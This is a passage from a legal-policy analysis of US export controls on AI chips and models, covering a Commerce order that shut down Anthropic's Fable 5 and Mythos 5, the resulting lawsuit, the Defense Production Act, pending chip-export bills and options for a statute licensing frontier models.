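The rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips that the Diffusion Rule had introduced. In the new rule, BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include "import restrictions". ECRA does not authorize import restrictions on a whole country, so the President would need another statute to impose them, and Section 232 is an obvious candidate.

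### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a more capable version that it mostly restricts to vetted organisations, DW reported. Late on 12 June, it disabled both after the Commerce Department ordered it to block access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026).

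The order did not mention American customers. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

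Commerce did not publish the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic described it as an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities". Reuters obtained the letter, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Kim (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* that the letter's rationale was that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. By Anthropic's account, the concern began with a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. The company considered the technique narrow and the software flaws it had exposed minor and already public.

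The reason given in the letter suggests that its legal basis is an existing regulation. An exporter needs a licence for any item that it knows will go to a military intelligence agency in China, Russia or certain other countries, and BIS can extend that requirement by letter to transactions where the risk of diversion is too high. If Commerce relied on this, it could justify blocking a Canadian customer on the theory that a Chinese officer might use that customer's account.

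The legal argument is weakest on whether anyone exported anything. Wiley explains that BIS had long treated software on an American server as staying in the United States when foreigners used it remotely, provided they could not download it and received no code. Fable's customers receive answers, and the weights stay on the servers. ECRA treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which might cover Anthropic's non-citizen engineers but is a poor fit for a customer typing a question.

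The government can argue that some of a chatbot's answers might themselves contain controlled technology, such as details of how to build a weapon. It can also point out that ECRA lets it control what Americans do to support foreign military intelligence services, whether or not they export an item. However, ECRA incorporates IEEPA's protection for "information or informational materials", with some exceptions for controlled technology, and nobody knows how a court would apply that protection to a chatbot.

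Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion accused the government of exceeding ECRA, IEEPA and the APA.

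ECRA's exemption would be an obstacle to the APA claim unless the order rested on IEEPA, which has no such exemption. The ECRA claim is stronger than the one in *Changji Esquel* because Legion could cite BIS's own view of what an export is. That view probably would not meet the "clear and mandatory" test, since an agency's past opinions are not a prohibition by Congress.

No court appears to have ruled on these claims. The models were still offline on 24 June. BIS can both send and lift a letter privately, and by November Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.2, to the general public. Once customers have a product back, a judge will usually dismiss their suit as moot unless they can show that the government is likely to do the same thing again. A short order like this can therefore end before a court decides whether it was lawful.

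### The case for using export law

Export law suits safety conditions on chips better than import law does, because Congress wrote it to control who receives an item and what they do with it. Imposing a data centre security condition under Section 232 requires an argument about what it means to "adjust" imports, whereas export licences routinely carry such conditions. BIS has already used licences and standing approvals to require customer checks, limits on remote users, security plans and inspections.

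Unlike Section 232, ECRA also covers American-made chips. An accelerator packaged in Arizona in 2029 will need the same licence for export to Malaysia as one packaged in Taiwan. A buyer cannot pay extra to avoid the condition. The ban on licence fees makes it harder for a president to use the licence to raise money.

ECRA's main limit is that it requires a foreign element. If an American developer buys accelerators in Texas and trains a model there with American staff, it exports nothing, and most of the largest frontier developers train in the United States. Officials could reach such a company through its foreign customers and employees, as they did with Anthropic. But an order about foreigners that also cuts off a product for Americans indirectly regulates the domestic market, and a court might eventually recognize that.

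The Act's purposes are also narrower than AI safety. Its policy statement refers to other countries' military potential, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism and foreign policy. A condition meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon fits these purposes well. A condition meant to stop a developer from losing control of its own system would fit only if officials could explain the foreign danger, although few courts would look closely at the explanation.

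### The case against relying on it

What protects BIS's rules from courts does nothing to protect them from the next change of policy. BIS can withdraw a condition as easily as it imposes one, and the recent record is poor:

| Measure | Notice before it applied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Four months | BIS dropped it two days before most duties began |
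| H20 letter, April 2025 | None | The government promised licences after three months |
| Rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, September 2025 | None | BIS suspended it for a year after six weeks |
| Fable and Mythos order, June 2026 | Hours | Still in force after 12 days; a successor was on general sale by November |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Three days | In force |

The suspension in the third row, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), was part of a truce with China, and the US government demanded money in return for the H20 licences. A data-centre operator in Malaysia deciding whether to spend heavily on security would reasonably wonder whether the requirement would still be in force when construction finished.

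Acting quickly has advantages. If a newly released model gave a hostile intelligence service a dangerous new ability, a 270-day investigation would be useless, and the service could learn what to look for from a public proposal. Fast action can also produce stable rules. The 2022 letter to Nvidia led within weeks to controls that have lasted in some form ever since. But if officials never follow a letter with a rule, nobody outside the government can check their reasons for the letter.

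A letter carries a greater risk of abuse than a rule because it can single out one company. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon when it lost its two best products. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. A judge in California later called that label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled the other way in a parallel case, holding that the Pentagon's security concerns justified excluding Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*).

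No one has shown that the June order was also retaliation. It came from a different department, and the letter gave a specific reason. But a company has less power to challenge an order under ECRA than Anthropic had in the Pentagon cases. There, Anthropic could make the Pentagon defend its evidence in court, and two courts weighed that evidence and disagreed. Against Commerce, it would have had to prove a constitutional violation or a clear breach of the statute, without the right to ordinary review of the evidence.

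Companies also have reasons not to fight BIS's orders, because they will need its approval again. Anthropic called the June order disproportionate and objected to how the government had handled it, but did not join Legion's lawsuit and said it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

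## What licensing by new statute would add

Anthropic was asking for a process that no federal law provides. An American company does not need permission to train or release a frontier model, and the reviews that President Trump ordered in June 2026 are officially voluntary. Trade statutes are a poor substitute because they apply only when goods or technology cross a border or a foreigner is involved. They do not cover chips made and used in the United States, and the government cannot use them to require an American developer to train carefully or to test a finished model before releasing it to Americans. Congress could regulate all of this through its power over interstate commerce. If it did so in plain words, the major questions doctrine would pose little obstacle.

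### The Defense Production Act

The existing law closest to a licensing statute is the Defense Production Act. Title I lets the President allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill defence orders before other orders. Section 705 lets the President demand reports and inspect records, including to study whether American industry can support national defence. Both powers apply to chips made in the United States as well as imported ones.

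President Biden's 2023 order on AI used Section 705 to require reports from two groups:

- **Developers** training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. They had to describe the training, the results of safety tests, and how they protected the model weights.
- **Owners of large computing clusters**, meaning machines in one data centre, joined by fast network links, with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second. They had to report where the cluster was and how powerful it was.

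Counting 16-bit operations, the cluster threshold works out at:

10^20 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 101,000 H200s

At 1.4 kilowatts each, those 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts. But 29,000 H200s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days, so many sites able to train a reportable model would have been too small to count as reportable clusters. Officials would have learned of training runs at those sites only from the developers.

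In September 2024 BIS proposed turning these requests into regular quarterly reporting, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Revoking the order did not repeal the law behind it, so a later president could restart the reports by executive order, and the next could stop them again.

The Act is also weak as a safety law. A developer that reported a reckless training plan, truthfully and on time, would have complied with Section 705. The section itself caps the fine for wilfully refusing to report at $10,000, although an executive could also go to prison for up to a year. Title I could delay a developer's chips by putting military orders first, but that supplies the armed forces without setting any standard for the developer to meet.

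### The chip bills in the defence package

Congress is much closer to passing new limits on chip exports than to passing any rule for AI development at home. Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills in November 2026, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). They hoped to attach the bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

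| Bill | Trigger | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) | A licence application to send data-centre AI chips to China, Russia or another listed country | Ban the fastest chips; make Commerce notify Congress before it licenses others | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Sending AI chips to a foreign country, or transferring them within one | Make Commerce require a check that chips have not been diverted | Same |
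| MATCH Act | Sale or servicing of chip-making equipment for China | Press allies to match American limits | Same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Chinese companies renting chips in foreign data centres | Give Commerce power to stop it | Pending; the defence bill may include similar language |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first three bills earlier in the year, according to *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (The Straits Times, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), while the chip measures advanced in the Senate's version. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,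 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the final text was due within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on that text.

### How the AI OVERWATCH Act would work

The first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would have BIS send each chip licence application to two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving it. BIS could then issue the licence unless Congress enacted a joint resolution forbidding it. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer will not help a hostile military or intelligence service, and that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips.

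The bill would cover chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some slower ones with fast memory or fast connections. The memory criterion would include the H20, whose TPP is just under the limits. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) described the bill as covering anything at least as capable as the H20.

In June, Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, offered a tougher version as an amendment to the defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It would ban sales to the listed countries of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which includes the Blackwell but not the H200 or the MI325X. It would also ban any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 with a TPP of at least 4,800. A new chip as fast as the H200 would therefore be illegal to sell to China, while the H200 could still get a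 licence. The date rule would stop Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just below the 21,000 threshold.

Both versions would cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on chips and China. The strategy has no due date, so an administration that opposed sales could maintain the freeze by never finishing the strategy. Faisal reports that the negotiated version bans Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. A freeze on H200 licences would also leave almost nothing subject to the January 2026 duty.

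FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, argues that the bill would merely extend to chips the oversight that Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. But Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution, which the President can veto. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

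Mast's first version gave a chip resolution the fast-track procedures that the Senate uses for arms sales. The June version replaced them with a limit on which licence details a resolution may mention. Without a fast track, 30 days is very little time to pass a resolution. The review could still change a sale, since officials often negotiate with committee leaders before sending formal notice of an arms deal. The ban on the fastest chips would do more than the review, because it would not need Congress to act again.

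### The Chip Security Act

The location-verification text dates from August 2025, when Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding it to that year's defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would have given Commerce a year to require that AI chips carry a "chip security mechanism" before export. Either a ping-based location check or regular audits at the buyer's site would have qualified. The requirement would have applied to companies that design chips, such as Nvidia, not to manufacturers such as TSMC. The text did not require a kill switch or any new hardware. The draft still contained a bracketed question about what records the government was supposed to keep.

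The committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares it with the original bill of May 2025. Rehman has no legal training, but the objections are mostly about deadlines and wording. Commerce would have a year to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days. It would have two years to study improvements and "may" require them within two more years, where the original said "shall". If the bill became law in December 2026, better safeguards might not be compulsory until December 2030, or ever. The inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler who knew the schedule could bring chips back in time to be counted.

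The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing. Faisal reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its processor-tracking software, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain.

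None of the four bills would set rules for a chip that stays in the United States. The AI OVERWATCH Act comes closest. It would let "trusted" American companies run chips in foreign data centres without a licence for each shipment if they met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and remote access, passed annual audits or attested to compliance, and kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American developer that builds only in the United States would have no reason to apply for this exemption.

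### Proposals to license or test models

Bills that would reach developers directly have made much less progress. In December 2024 a bipartisan group of senators proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created a review office in the Commerce Department to oversee the largest models, because those models might help someone carry out a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack. The bill expired when that Congress ended weeks later.

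In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, wherever the chips were made. They would have to submit the model to a Department of Energy testing programme and could not release it without complying. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

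States have moved faster. California's SB 53, signed in the same month, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

Supporters of a federal licence can point to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which showed that the government will block a model even without a law for that purpose. Under a statute, the company would at least know which test it had failed. Opponents reply that requiring approval before release would slow American companies but not foreign ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023 but told senators in 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

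### What a lasting law would need

The hardest provision to write is the threshold, because both of the usual measures go out of date. A fixed TPP limit covers more chips every year as ordinary ones get faster. A fixed training limit covers fewer of the capable models over time, because better methods let developers build them with less computation. If those methods cut the requirement threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, far below a limit of 10^26. Cheaper chips would meanwhile push more harmless models above that limit.

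Congress could set a starting threshold and let an agency change it in response to test results, provided the agency published its reasons. Under Mast's much more cautious June text, Commerce could not adjust the thresholds until two years after the strategy, and then only after consulting Congress and winning a majority vote of an interagency committee. These limits are a reasonable guard against an administration that wants to loosen the rules, but they would also delay one trying to close a dangerous loophole. SB 53 falls between these approaches by requiring a state department to recommend updates every year.

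The law would also need standards that an inspector can check. The AI OVERWATCH Act refers to "reasonable security standards" and leaves Commerce to define them in regulations, which it would have 90 days to write after consulting the public. A domestic law could do the same if it set minimum requirements, such as who may copy the weights and which dangerous abilities a developer must test for.

The Constitution may require any licensing scheme for publishing model weights to include deadlines and appeals. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor had to decide quickly and go promptly to court to block a film. A federal appeals court relied on that principle in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) to reject export licensing of encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not a precedent, and judges may treat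 weights differently from code that people read. But a law that let officials delay a decision indefinitely would be easy to challenge.

How far courts could review decisions under the chip bills depends heavily on where Congress puts the text. The AI OVERWATCH Act would add a section to the part of ECRA that exempts BIS from ordinary judicial review, so licensing decisions under that section would also be exempt. Huizenga's amendment is outside ECRA, and courts would probably apply the usual test of reasonableness to Commerce's rules under it. A licence for American developers would need at least that much review, with a procedure for judges to see secret evidence.

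Finally, a licensing law could make it harder for a president to leave its rules unenforced. In 2024 Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale, which took another year. A licensing law could assign inspections to a named agency with its own budget, require regular reports to Congress, and let states or competitors sue when officials ignored a violation.

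### What a statute would cost

Legislation is slow even when nearly everyone agrees. The Chip Security Act passed its House committee unanimously but had still not become law 19 months after its introduction. In that time, BIS lifted the H20 restriction, imposed and suspended its rule on subsidiaries, opened H200 sales to China, and restricted remote access. The chip bills also gained much of their momentum from the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to keep the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for chips, out of the defence bill.

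That history also shows how large companies could shape a licensing law. Rehman suspects, without direct evidence, that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines in the Chip Security Act. A licence can favour big companies even if they oppose it, because they can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over far more revenue. The exemption for trusted American companies would suit the largest cloud providers, while foreign rivals would have to wait for Commerce to decide whether to include them. A high training threshold would limit this problem by exempting small developers.

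The administration mainly objects to losing control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the government needed no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). The Information Technology Industry Council, another trade group that includes Nvidia, argues that the bills would complicate export policy and hurt American competitiveness. Beijing has denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026)).

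A new statute would mostly limit the government's flexibility to loosen controls. BIS could still tighten them overnight under ECRA, but it could no longer license a Blackwell chip for China in exchange for something else. If Congress had written the rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies into law, for example, the President would have had one less thing to offer China in the October 2025 truce. Many supporters of the bills would see that as an advantage because they do not want a president to trade away chip controls at all.
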